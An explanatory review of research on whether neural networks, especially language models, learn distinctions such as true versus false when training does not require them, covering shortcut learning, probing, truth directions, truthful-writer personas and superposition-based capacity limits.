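# Whether neural networks robustly learn safety-relevant distinctions that training does not require

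## What does it mean for training not to require a distinction?

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. It consists of layers of simple processing units, and training adjusts the strengths, or weights, of the connections between them. The language models behind chatbots are neural networks trained on text. Their developers want them to distinguish true claims from false ones, reliable sources from unreliable ones, and a user's instructions from a sentence on a web page the model is reading. Nobody programs these distinctions in, so a model has them only if training produced them, and a model can often do very well in training without them.

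Suppose a language model is trained to predict encyclopedia articles and posts from an anonymous forum, and the articles are right more often. *Taken out of context* (2023), a study of what language models can learn about themselves from training text, uses a similar example, saying that a model has to learn that Wikipedia is more reliable than 4chan to end up with accurate information. But the two kinds of text also differ in style, so the model could track either reliability or only style and make the same predictions on most of the training text. The predictions would differ when a forum user explains chemistry correctly in slang, or when somebody writes nonsense in the tone of an encyclopedia.

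There is some reason to expect models to learn more than style. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) hypothesise that training text comes from truthful and untruthful groups of writers, each with shared habits. On their account, a model can use those habits to separate truth from falsehood even though no sentence is labelled as true. But the habits of truthful writers are also cues that a liar can copy, and language models do pick up cues of this sort. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) describes a learned association between sentence patterns and subject areas in models that had already gone through many rounds of further training.

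### How training works

Training usually scores a model by its loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions lie from the training data. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came, so a higher probability means a smaller loss. The training program then uses gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would change with each weight and moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, as *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) explains. Each step follows the slope of the loss, so it doesn't push the weights towards a distinction that would leave the loss unchanged. The model may still learn the distinction as a by-product of something else.

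Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, a model processes billions or trillions of examples and becomes a so-called base model. In post-training, developers refine the base model for a purpose by training it further on chosen examples or, in the words of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by "rewarding" desirable outputs and "penalising" undesirable ones.

A feature is a property of the input that a model may compute, such as whether a statement is true. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, instead reserves the word for a structure inside the network that both predicts a concept and influences the output. Activations are the numerical values that a network's units take on as it processes an input, and they carry the features that the network computes. Capacity is the limited room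 a network has for representing features. In superposition, a network can store more features than it has dimensions, but the features interfere with one another. The survey still treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

To find out whether a model's activations contain a feature, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the feature from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the feature is decodable, but the model may not use it.

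### Required and optional distinctions

How strongly gradient descent favors a feature depends on the feature's utility, which is how much representing it lowers the training loss, taking into account how often it helps. As an invented example, suppose that telling a reliable post from an unreliable one raised the probability of the correct next token from 0.5 to 0.9. The loss on that token would fall from 0.69 to 0.11, but if such a token came up once in 100,000, the average loss would fall by only about 0.000006.

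Training requires a distinction when the loss cannot fall far without it. For example, a model that predicts both English and French text has to tell the two languages apart, because nearly every next word depends on which language the text is in. Gradient descent reliably produces distinctions like this one.

In the example of the encyclopedia and the forum, by contrast, tracking reliability lowers the loss, but a model can get most of that gain from style. Once it uses style, tracking reliability improves its predictions only on texts where style and reliability don't match. Developers sometimes supply such a cue themselves by adding tags. A source tag, such as a web address, is placed with a document in training to mark its origin. A role tag marks for a chat model whether text comes from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. A model may rely on a tag, or on the phrasing that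 usually goes with it, without computing anything about trustworthiness.

A distinction may also have no effect on the loss at all. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) built such a case in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and for one version of the task they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. Probes of these networks still recovered the tense of new sentences with about 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and did about as well on networks trained on an unrestricted sample of the same size.

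Much of that came from the word vectors the networks started with, which had been trained on ordinary text, where tense matters. When Ravichander and colleagues started networks from random word vectors instead, the tense probe's accuracy dropped to between 60% and 63%. Whether training requires a distinction therefore depends on the model's whole training history. Post-training may give a model no reason to separate true from false, but the model may still have a feature that does so, left over from pretraining.

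An optional distinction is one that a model can ignore, or replace with a cue, with little or no increase in training loss. When the intended distinction, the one the developers want the model to rely on, is optional, good scores are poor evidence that the model has learned it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that score equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Which model it returns can depend on the random seed, an arbitrary number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples.

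D'Amour and colleagues distinguish cases where training leaves the choice open from cases where a cue lowers the loss further than the intended distinction could. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged to be cancerous, and a network that learned to diagnose lesions from those photographs relied heavily on the ink. The marks may have reflected information that the picture of the lesion did not contain, in which case the best possible score required using them. Retraining with different random seeds helps to tell the two cases apart. If the cue lowers the loss further, the resulting networks should share the defect. If training leaves the choice open, they should perform similarly on ordinary tests but differ on stress tests, which are inputs designed to check one particular behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues found such differences in every application they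 examined, including medical imaging and language processing.

### Shortcut learning

The standard name for relying on the wrong cue, shortcut learning, comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020). A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in training but not in other conditions. They argued that many failures researchers had treated separately had this same cause.

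Their simplest demonstration used pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network learned to sort them and did well on new images with the same layout. When the experimenters moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to random guessing because it had learned location. At least three rules fitted the training images (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller). Finding out which rule the network was using required testing it on out-of-distribution data, meaning data unlike the training data.

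Nothing in the training images marks shape as the right answer, either; that is a human expectation. Geirhos and colleagues attribute the shortcut the network learned to a combination of architecture, data, loss and optimiser. They point out that a convolutional network could not have learned this shortcut, because it processes every region of an image in the same way.

Shortcut learning has persisted through six years of larger datasets and models. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) notes that it still occurs in large models that combine images and language, and concludes that scale alone is not enough to solve the problem. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) looks for shortcuts in the large general-purpose image collections that developers now use to train vision models. Earlier work on the same kind of cue mostly studied specialised tasks.

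### Absent, unused or fragile

When a model fails to respect the intended distinction, the feature that encodes it may be absent from the model's activations, or it may be decodable from them but unused. The model may also use the feature in familiar conditions but not out of distribution. These failures call for different remedies, and we cannot tell which has occurred from the wrong answers alone.

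A failed probe suggests that a network does not represent a feature, but probe results need a fair baseline because a network carries a good deal of information about its input even before training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, could decode an object's colour perfectly from one layer of an untrained image network, so they compared each trained network with its untrained version. Training a network to recognise one feature, such as shape, made the other features harder to decode than before, though accuracy stayed above chance. At least for simple visual properties, training seems to weaken features that are irrelevant to the task without erasing them.

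Real cases of the unused feature are easy to find. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested a language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on short medical cases written by physicians. A probe separated the hazardous cases from the benign ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 98.2% (the chance that it ranks a random hazardous case above a random benign one). The model's own answers caught 45.1% of the hazards. The paper reports the difference as a gap of 53 percentage points, but a ranking score and a detection rate are different quantities and shouldn't be subtracted. A model with a high threshold for flagging a case will miss hazards that it ranks correctly. Still, missing more than half of the hazards is a serious failure when the information needed to detect them was present in the model.

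Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, avoids this difficulty by measuring how well a model's answers separate two classes, independently of any bias towards one answer. He studied six base models and their post-trained versions. For statements containing a negation, probes decoded truth at or near ceiling in every model, but the answers of several base models did not reflect it until post-training corrected them.

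The direct way to test whether a model uses a property is to remove it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) remove a property from a model's activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes. If the output stays the same, the model was not relying on the property, however well a probe could read it. In their experiments on the language model BERT, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much removing the property changed the model's behaviour.

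A fragile feature passes that test on familiar data and fails elsewhere. For example, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments to a model's post-training, each saying whether a person or an AI had written a news text. The model became better at judging newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but it tended to rate human chat messages as more AI-like than those written by AI. A probe that he had fitted to news texts in the base model made the same error on the chats. The model had learned from the labels to rely on some feature that indicated AI authorship in news texts but was misleading in chats.

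A model can fail on unfamiliar data because it never used the intended feature, or because it relied on it in a way that did not generalize. Removing the feature and testing the model on familiar data distinguishes these cases, because performance drops only if the model used the feature.

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used behaviour alone to distinguish models that lack a feature from models that represent it but don't use it. They tested versions of the language model RoBERTa pretrained on between one million and about 30 billion words. First they checked that a version could learn to classify sentences by a grammatical feature, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", when nothing else predicted the label. Then they trained it on sentences where a surface cue predicted the label equally well (the word "the" came before "a" in all the positive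 examples and in none of the others), and tested it on sentences where the grammar and the cue disagreed. Versions with little pretraining passed the first check but then followed the surface cue. Only the version pretrained on about 30 billion words favoured grammar with any regularity, which shows that the models needed far more text to learn to rely on a feature than to represent it.

The same test would work for the encyclopedia and the forum, given enough accurate forum posts in slang and enough false articles in good encyclopedic prose.

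### Three candidate explanations

A network might fail to learn or use a distinction that its developers care about because it has too little capacity. In the toy model of *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), the dimension of the space in which the network stores its features limits its total capacity, and training allocates capacity to each feature according to how much a little more would lower the loss. The network could then leave out a distinction with low utility and represent more useful ones instead. If this is the reason, a larger network trained on the same data should learn the distinction.

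Alternatively, the network may have spare capacity, but learning the distinction may reduce the loss so little or so rarely that gradient descent hardly moves towards it. In that case, enlarging the network would do little, but adding texts in which the distinction matters should help a great deal.

The remaining candidate explanation is competition from an easier cue. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) explains that once a network classifies examples correctly using a feature it learned quickly, those examples contribute too little to the gradient for it to learn anything else. The paper demonstrates this with a network of 500 hidden units that classifies points in a plane. When the points were shifted slightly so that the horizontal coordinate was enough to classify them, the network ignored the vertical coordinate. Neither longer training nor a different architecture helped. Limited capacity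 is not a plausible reason, since the network had 500 hidden units for two coordinates. If competition is the cause, removing the easier cue should be enough for the network to learn the distinction, even if the network is no larger and the distinction is no more frequent than before.

The explanations overlap, which makes them harder to test. An easy cue reduces the remaining reward for learning the intended feature, and a small reward keeps a feature from being learned only when capacity is scarce. But the explanations can also apply separately. Hermann and Lampinen found cases in which an easy cue suppressed a harder feature that predicted the label more reliably, even though using the harder feature would have reduced the loss further.

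## When does predicting text reward a model for separating true from false?

A language model lowers its loss by predicting the text that people wrote, including their mistakes. If a web page claims that the Moon landing was a hoax, "hoax" is the right prediction, and a model that gives the word a low probability because the claim is false will have a higher loss. Knowing whether a sentence is true helps a model predict the text that follows only if true and false sentences tend to be followed by different text.

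*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that predicting text often rewards a model for separating true from false. Its truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page that calls the Moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that separates true from false could raise the probability of "flat" on that page and leave it low elsewhere.

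### What the distinction is worth

Ravfogel and colleagues calculated the gain for an artificial language in which each text has four tokens, x y x′ y′. The tokens are a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Each subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). For each text, a program draws a hidden bit T, which is 1 with probability ρ. If T is 1, both attributes are correct; otherwise, the program picks both at random from the full list of attributes. It chooses the two subjects independently, so the first pair helps predict the second only by giving evidence about T.

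Suppose a model has memorised all the correct attributes and has to predict y′. If it ignores T, its best prediction gives g(x′) a probability of about ρ and spreads the rest evenly over the list. But the first pair reveals T almost perfectly. If y is not g(x), the text must be false, and if y is g(x), the text is almost certainly true, since a random pick is rarely right. A model that uses this can give g(x′) a probability close to 1 in true texts and spread the probability evenly over the list in false ones.

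In a true text, using T reduces the loss on y′ from log(1/ρ) to nearly zero. In a false text no model can guess the random attribute, but a model that ignores T loses an additional log(1/(1 − ρ)) because it put most of the probability on the correct attribute. With a long list of attributes, the average saving is

H₂(ρ) = ρ log₂(1/ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂(1/(1 − ρ)).

This is the binary entropy of ρ, in bits (one bit is 0.69 in natural-logarithm units).

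| Share of true texts (ρ) | Part of the saving from true texts | Part from false texts | Average saving per text, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 0.9 | 0.137 | 0.332 | 0.469 |
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 0.066 | 0.081 |

When 99% of texts are true (ρ = 0.99), the reduction in prediction loss is about a twelfth of its maximum, and four fifths of that reduction comes from the 1% of texts that are false.

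The result also holds if the falsehoods aren't random. Suppose that each subject had one fixed wrong attribute, and that all false texts used it. A model that ignored T would have to divide the probability between two attributes, for a loss of H₂(ρ). A model that used T would predict y′ perfectly, so using T would again reduce the loss by H₂(ρ). In this version, the correct attributes differ from the wrong ones only in frequency. Ravfogel and colleagues also define truth by frequency in their artificial language. The true attribute is the one that appears most often with its subject, so a misconception that most writers shared would count as true.

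### How a one-layer model forms a truth direction

Current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Their attention layers add information from earlier tokens to the current token's vector. Ravfogel and colleagues analysed a very small transformer with one attention layer, which weights all the tokens so far equally. A normalisation step then rescales the resulting vector to a fixed length. Training adjusts only a matrix that determines what each token contributes.

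After training, a subject such as "France" contributes its correct attribute with a plus sign and itself with a minus sign. An attribute such as "Paris" contributes the subject it belongs to with a plus sign and itself with a minus sign. Writing [z] for the direction that stands for token z, and g⁻¹(y) for the subject to which y belongs, the first pair adds up to

β₁[g(x)] − β₂[y] − α₁[x] + α₂[g⁻¹(y)],

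where all four coefficients are positive. For "France Paris", [g(x)] and [y] are both Paris, and [x] and [g⁻¹(y)] are both France, so the terms largely cancel. For "France Rome" nothing cancels. The squared length of this sum is therefore greater after a false pair, by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂.

At this stage a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, cannot separate true from false at the attribute token. Normalisation then divides the whole activation vector by its length, so any component that is the same in every text, such as the one marking the token's position, comes out larger after a true pair than after a false one. That component is now a truth direction, which a linear probe can use to separate the two. The rescaling also raises the probability the model assigns to g(x′) after a true pair, which lowers the loss. After a false pair, g(x) and g(x′) receive equal scores.

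Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a version in which all the weights could change, with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99. Within the first 1,000 batches of examples, the model had memorised the facts and predicted the correct attribute with near certainty, even in false texts. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts. At about the same time, the model became less confident in false texts.

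A larger share of true texts delayed the second phase, but the direction still appeared at ρ = 0.999, where using T saves only 0.011 bits per text. Separation also persisted across nearly all the tested combinations of model width and number of facts, and weakened only in the narrowest models, which had 32 dimensions. Small savings were enough here, but the network had almost nothing else to learn.

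### A truth direction without any false text

When every training text is true, H₂(ρ) is zero and separating true from false has no utility. The simplest model, which has fixed attention, still formed a truth direction and separated false texts from true ones, although it had never processed a false text in training.

The derivation indicates that this happens because fixed attention mixes the first pair into the prediction of y′, even though that pair is irrelevant when all the texts are true. After normalisation, anything left over from the first pair lowers the right answer's score, so gradient descent adjusts y's contribution to cancel x's. The two cancel only when y is the correct attribute, so a false pair leaves a remainder.

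The effect disappeared when Ravfogel and colleagues also trained the attention. The model quickly learned to attend to the current token and ignore the first pair, which removed the interference more directly. The vector from which the model predicts y′ then contained no information about whether the first pair was true. A small change to the architecture can thus remove a distinction that a model learned only as a by-product.

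### Does real text have this structure?

The case that ordinary training rewards a model for separating true from false depends on how strongly true and false statements cluster in real documents. Ravfogel and colleagues measured this using only the 71,274 events that Li, Peng and colleagues had labelled, for *MAVEN-FACT* (2024), as certainly having happened or certainly not having happened. They treated the first group as true and the second as false. The proportion of false events was 0.0209. The probability that two events from the same document were both false was 0.0009, compared with 0.0209² = 0.00044 if the labels were independent.

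If one event in a document is labeled certain-false, the probability that another event in it is too is about 4.3%, roughly twice the 2.1% expected by chance. A statistical test indicates that this is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but with so many events even a weak association would pass the test.

The size of the association is easier to judge in bits. For a pair of events there are four possible combinations of labels, and the figures imply the following probabilities:

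- Both are false: 0.0009.
- Only the first is false: 0.0200.
- Only the second is false: 0.0200.
- Neither is false: 0.9591.

The mutual information, which is the average amount that one label reveals about the other, is about 0.0003 bits. It is calculated by multiplying each probability by the base-2 logarithm of its ratio to the value under independence, then adding the results. In the artificial language with the same share of false texts, the first pair would reveal nearly everything about T, which amounts to 0.146 bits, or about 500 times as much.

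A model can combine evidence from a whole document. The documents contain about 24 of these events on average. If each of the other 23 contributed 0.0003 bits, the total would be about 0.007 bits, which is still less than a twentieth of the value in the artificial language.

The larger problem is that the labels record whether an event happened according to the text, not whether the text is true. Li and colleagues asked annotators to judge from the text alone. The "certain-false" label marks an event that is "certain not to happen or have happened", and annotators looked for cues such as "did not" or "prevent". In one example, a train driver applied the brakes but was unable to stop in time. The event "stop" gets the negative label, even though the sentence may be true. An accurate article about a cancelled festival would contain many such events and no false claims.

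The documents are unlikely to contain false claims. Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news articles, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *MAVEN*, took them from the opening sections of English Wikipedia articles. About a third are on military conflicts. Events that failed to happen are more common in some subjects than in others, which could produce the clustering by itself.

The collection does contain disputed claims, mostly under labels that the analysis discarded. One article reports claims that militants bombed a bus because the company had refused to pay them protection money, which the militants deny. The annotators labelled the event "pay" as only possible. We can therefore learn little from the statistics about whether false claims cluster. A better test would need documents in which someone had checked each claim against outside evidence.

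### Signs of the same structure in larger models

The behaviour of trained models also supports the hypothesis. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Meta's language model Llama-3-8B simple statements about which language a person speaks and measured the probability of the correct last word. That probability was about four and a half times lower when the statement followed two false statements instead of two true ones. We would expect this if the model had learned from its training text that one falsehood makes another more likely. It would also happen if the model had learned to continue whatever pattern the context sets, without representing truth.

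A linear probe separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in the model's middle and late layers. An intervention on the activations gives some evidence that truth is involved. Ravfogel and colleagues took the difference between the average activations for true and for false statements and added a multiple of it at one layer. This tended to make the correct answer more likely, even after false statements. They tested only one kind of fact, though, and Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, find that truth directions change with the layer, the task and the instructions.

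The two phases were less distinct in Pythia-6.9B, a large language model whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training. After 1,000 training steps it completed fewer than 1% of the test facts, and a probe could not distinguish true contexts from false ones. By step 20,000 it completed 66% of the facts and the probe's AUROC was 0.75. At the end of training the figures were 88% and 0.83. Memorisation and separation rose together, perhaps because the model kept encountering new facts. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no evidence that normalisation produces the separation in Pythia, where the separation builds up gradually over many layers. Their small model shows one way a truth direction can form, but in large models it may well form differently.

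### Groups of truthful writers

In the artificial language, a model can detect a false text only by comparing it with memorised facts. Real text offers easier cues, such as the habits that truthful writers share, according to the persona account of Joshi and colleagues.

If a model infers from such habits which kind of writer to imitate, it should settle on a truthful or untruthful manner before it answers. Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, with questions from TruthfulQA, a test designed to elicit popular misconceptions. A probe predicted whether the coming answer would be truthful from the model's activations on the question alone. Its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, was about 65%, above guessing but not high. They suggest that the probe picked up the style of the question or a false assumption in it, which would be a cue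 to falsehood rather than a judgment of it.

They also trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to most of the questions and tested it on the rest. An automatic judge rated 39% of its answers truthful before this training and 74% after. Training on untruthful answers instead reduced the share to 10%. The test questions were factually unrelated to the training questions, so the model could not have learned their answers from the training. Practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain either, since training on ordinary trivia left truthfulness the same or lower.

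But as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer. A model could therefore improve by learning to reject the premise. On misconceptions from a different collection, the same training raised truthfulness only from 54% to 59%, a difference well within the margin of error. These results are weak evidence for a general feature of truthfulness.

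Their best evidence that training data must contain a truthful group comes from an experiment with small transformers trained on arithmetic. Each equation began with the name of a fictional author, which works like a source tag. Each operator had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction. In one version of the data, some authors usually applied the true meaning to every operator and others usually applied the false one. In the other version, each of these authors was right about some operators and wrong about others, and there was little overlap between authors in which operators they were right about.

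The model was tested on an operator that some authors had never used in training. When the data contained a consistently truthful group, the model continued correctly for a new author who had been truthful so far. Without such a group, it tended to give a wrong answer for that author, apparently because the most similar author in the training data was wrong about that operator. Both versions of the data showed the model the true meaning of every operator, but without the truthful group, connecting those meanings did not help it predict the text.

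Probes of the model trained with a truthful group could recover both the true and the false answer to an equation, regardless of which author's name came before it. Joshi and colleagues infer that the model computes both answers and picks the one that suits the author. Such a model separates true from false well, but it uses the distinction to imitate untruthful authors as readily as truthful ones.

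### Equal numbers of right and wrong answers

Both accounts require a context that indicates whether the next statement will be true. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied what happens without such a context. The main training data consisted of 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. The wording of a problem did not indicate which solution would follow.

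The best prediction in this case gives half the probability to correct solutions and half to incorrect ones, because the loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Any preference for the correct solution must therefore come from how the network learns, for example because one rule that covers all the problems is easier to learn than thousands of unrelated errors.

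Researchers usually look for such a preference by checking whether a model gives a correct solution a higher probability than an incorrect one. This overstates the effect when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose a problem has ten possible wrong solutions, and a model gives a probability of 0.5 to the correct one and 0.05 to each of the others. The correct solution is ten times as likely as any single wrong one, even though the model is equally likely to produce a right or wrong solution.

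Krestnikov instead added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error-generating program could have produced, an average of twelve per problem, and calculated the correct solution's share of the combined probability of correct and wrong solutions. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores 50%, however many errors are possible.

With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters (adjustable weights) gave correct solutions a share of 59.0%. Comparing the correct solution only with the error that had appeared in training would have given 77.6%. Counting how often the correct solution won that comparison, scored by average probability per token, would have given 87.4%. These two pairwise figures overstate the margin above 50% by a factor of three to four. On a second set of problems, a model of the same size gave correct solutions a share of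 59.4%.

Smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution on the main data, with shares between 18.6% and 44.1%. These low shares don't mean that the models preferred errors, because small models also spread probability over strings that never occurred in training. Even a 3.5-million-parameter model trained without any errors gave the correct solution only 64% on a similar test.

Krestnikov also replaced the random errors with a single false rule for each type of problem, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c. The correct solutions then had no advantage. Their share was between 43.5% and 48.8%, and was closer to 50% when all the solutions compared had the same length. For models with 418 million to about 3 billion parameters, the share was within one percentage point of 50%. The exception was a rule that changed only the first multiplication in a derivation and left the other steps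 correct. With that rule, the correct solutions' share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters, and nobody has explained why.

The current version of the paper withdraws an earlier argument that models prefer truth because a true system is more compressible, meaning it takes less information to describe. The main evidence was that correct solutions won 47% of comparisons against one false rule but 79% when the data mixed two. When Krestnikov measured the share of probability given to correct solutions, it was 47.9% with one false rule and 47.8% with two. The win rate had risen because the probability of the errors was split between two forms.

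### Which falsehoods the loss penalises

The loss penalises whatever a model cannot predict, and some falsehoods are hard to predict. Slips, miscalculations and one-off inventions differ from one text to the next, so learning any one of them does little to reduce the loss. Krestnikov found that correct answers keep their advantage over this kind of error even when outnumbered. With four random errors for each correct solution, correct solutions had a 36% share, compared with the 20% that frequency alone would give.

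A false system that many writers repeat consistently has no such disadvantage. When Krestnikov made 60% of the solutions follow one false rule, a small model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% it did so in 90%. One rule produces only one wrong answer, so the pairwise measure is sound here. The same held for natural text. Models were trained on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of which had consistent substitutions such as "Japan" for every "France", and they did not favour the originals.

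Even varied errors lose their disadvantage if a model can learn when each one occurs. In another experiment, with models of at least 418 million parameters, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which of about ten errors appeared. The share of the correct solution fell to between 43% and 45%, compared with 54% to 57% when errors were random. The drop may reflect lower confidence in the correct solution rather than a shift towards the false ones, since the correct solution was still more probable than the error the digit selected.

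When the context signals a falsehood, through its style or other false statements nearby, separating true from false lowers the loss because it helps the model predict the falsehood. The same training that teaches a model to recognise a conspiracy theorist's page also teaches it to continue the page as the theorist would. It takes later training to get the model to state the truth regardless of context.

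False claims that sound true and true claims that sound false are rare enough that a model can predict most text well by tracking plausibility. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether snapshots of the OLMo3 models from throughout pretraining tracked truth or plausibility. They showed each snapshot a list of obviously true and obviously false statements, labelled as such, and then asked it to label common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Over the course of pretraining, the models repeatedly switched between following what is true and following what sounds true, while their scores on ordinary tests stayed stable.

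The switching continued after trillions of tokens, so too little training is probably not the cause. Wen and colleagues propose that the computations behind the two kinds of answer compete for limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of training determines which prevails. Across their tests, larger models relied on shallow patterns less often but still switched between the two kinds of answer on harder tasks. This is consistent with limited capacity, although larger models may also learn more from the same text for other reasons.

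## How is limited capacity divided among features?

Wen and colleagues propose that truth and plausibility compete for capacity, which would require capacity to be limited in some specific way. A layer's width, or number of dimensions, is the number of activations it has. Many researchers think that networks represent each feature as a direction in the space of possible activations, with stronger features moving the activations further along their directions. Features whose directions are at right angles do not interfere with one another, but a layer with 100 dimensions has room for only 100 such directions.

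Superposition avoids that limit by representing features as directions that overlap slightly. The overlap causes the interference, because when one feature is present, features with overlapping directions also appear slightly present.

### Sharing a dimension

To find out when superposition lowers the loss, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a very small network. Its input x is a list of n feature values, each of which is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list to m numbers, with m smaller than n, and the same matrix then has to restore it:

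x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of adjustable constants called biases. The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction, weighted by an importance that the experimenters set for each feature.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how often they were present. When all five were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

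A case with two equally important features and one dimension shows why it matters so much how often features are absent. Suppose each feature is present independently with probability p. The network can store the first feature and output a constant for the second, which gives an expected loss of p/3 − p²/4. Alternatively, it can store the first as a positive number and the second as a negative one. If only one feature is present, ReLU removes the false signal for the other and the reconstruction is perfect. If both are present, they partly cancel, so the expected loss is p²/3. At p = 0.01, sharing the dimension gives about a hundredth of the loss from dropping a feature, but at p = 1 it gives four times as much. The two losses are equal when each feature is present in 4/7 of inputs.

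Without ReLU, the false signal would remain whenever either feature was present. Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear network never gains from storing more features than it has dimensions. With ReLU, a feature can get its own dimension, share one, or get none, and the boundaries between these outcomes are sharp. Elhage and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that interference contributes to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error.

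### How much of a dimension each feature gets

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* defines the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Wᵢ is the vector that stores feature i and the dot product measures overlap. The sum includes i itself, so a feature that overlaps with nothing has a capacity of 1. Two features of equal length pointing in opposite directions have 1/2 each, and the five features of a regular pentagon have 2/5 each. The capacities never add up to more than the number of dimensions.

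Suppose that giving a feature more capacity never raises the loss. When capacity is divided optimally, a little more of it would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that has only part of a dimension. Otherwise, moving capacity from one of these features to another would lower the loss. Some features have a full dimension, the most they can use, because even the last bit of that capacity reduces the loss by more than this amount. Features have no capacity if the first bit would reduce the loss by less.

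Sharing also requires diminishing returns, meaning that each small addition of capacity to a feature is worth less than the one before. Several features can then have partial capacity at the same marginal value. If returns increase instead, completing one feature is always better than splitting the capacity between two, so every feature ends up with a capacity of 0 or 1.

The paper solves the problem exactly for a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squares, y = Σ vᵢxᵢ², with fewer neurons than features. The weight vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The features are independent and have the same distribution, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The solution depends on their kurtosis, the average of x⁴, which is high when a feature is usually zero and occasionally large. At a kurtosis of 7, a little more capacity for a feature that already has capacity C lowers the loss at the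 rate

2 (3v / (2C + 1))².

This rate falls from 18v² at C = 0 to 2v² at C = 1, so returns diminish. Let λ be the threshold importance, at which a feature only just earns a full dimension. Setting the rate equal to 2λ² gives

C = 1.5 v/λ − 0.5,

cut off at 0 and 1. A feature at the threshold gets a full dimension, a feature with half the threshold importance gets a quarter of a dimension, and a feature with less than a third of it gets nothing.

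The threshold depends on the competing features, because it is set so that the capacities add up to the number of available dimensions. For example, the formula divides the dimensions among seven features with importances of 10, 5, 5, 5, 5, 3 and 0 as follows.

| Dimensions | Importance 10 | Importance 5 (each of four) | Importance 3 | Importance 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
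| 3 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With two dimensions, the threshold is 10, and the feature of importance 3 gets no capacity because its importance is less than a third of that. With three dimensions, the threshold drops to 7.7, so that feature gets a small share, but most of the added capacity goes to the features of importance 5. The feature of importance 0 gets no capacity at any width. Storing it would raise the loss in this model, because the output would then respond to an input that is irrelevant to the answer.

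Rarer features are more likely to share capacity. For features that are uniformly distributed when present, a kurtosis of 7 means each is present about 26% of the time. If they are present more than 60% of the time, the kurtosis is below 3 and no sharing occurs. If they are present 1% of the time, the network ignores only features with less than about 1.1% of the threshold importance. But every feature in the model has the same distribution, so the model can't describe one rare feature among many common ones.

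In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the network of Elhage and colleagues on 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were present at a time on average. Even when all the features were equally frequent, narrow networks stored one group of them well and the rest hardly at all. A network can therefore fail to store a feature that is just as useful as the ones it stores. Beyond a critical width, the network stored every feature. When some features were rarer than others, it stored the rare ones last, and the critical width was larger.

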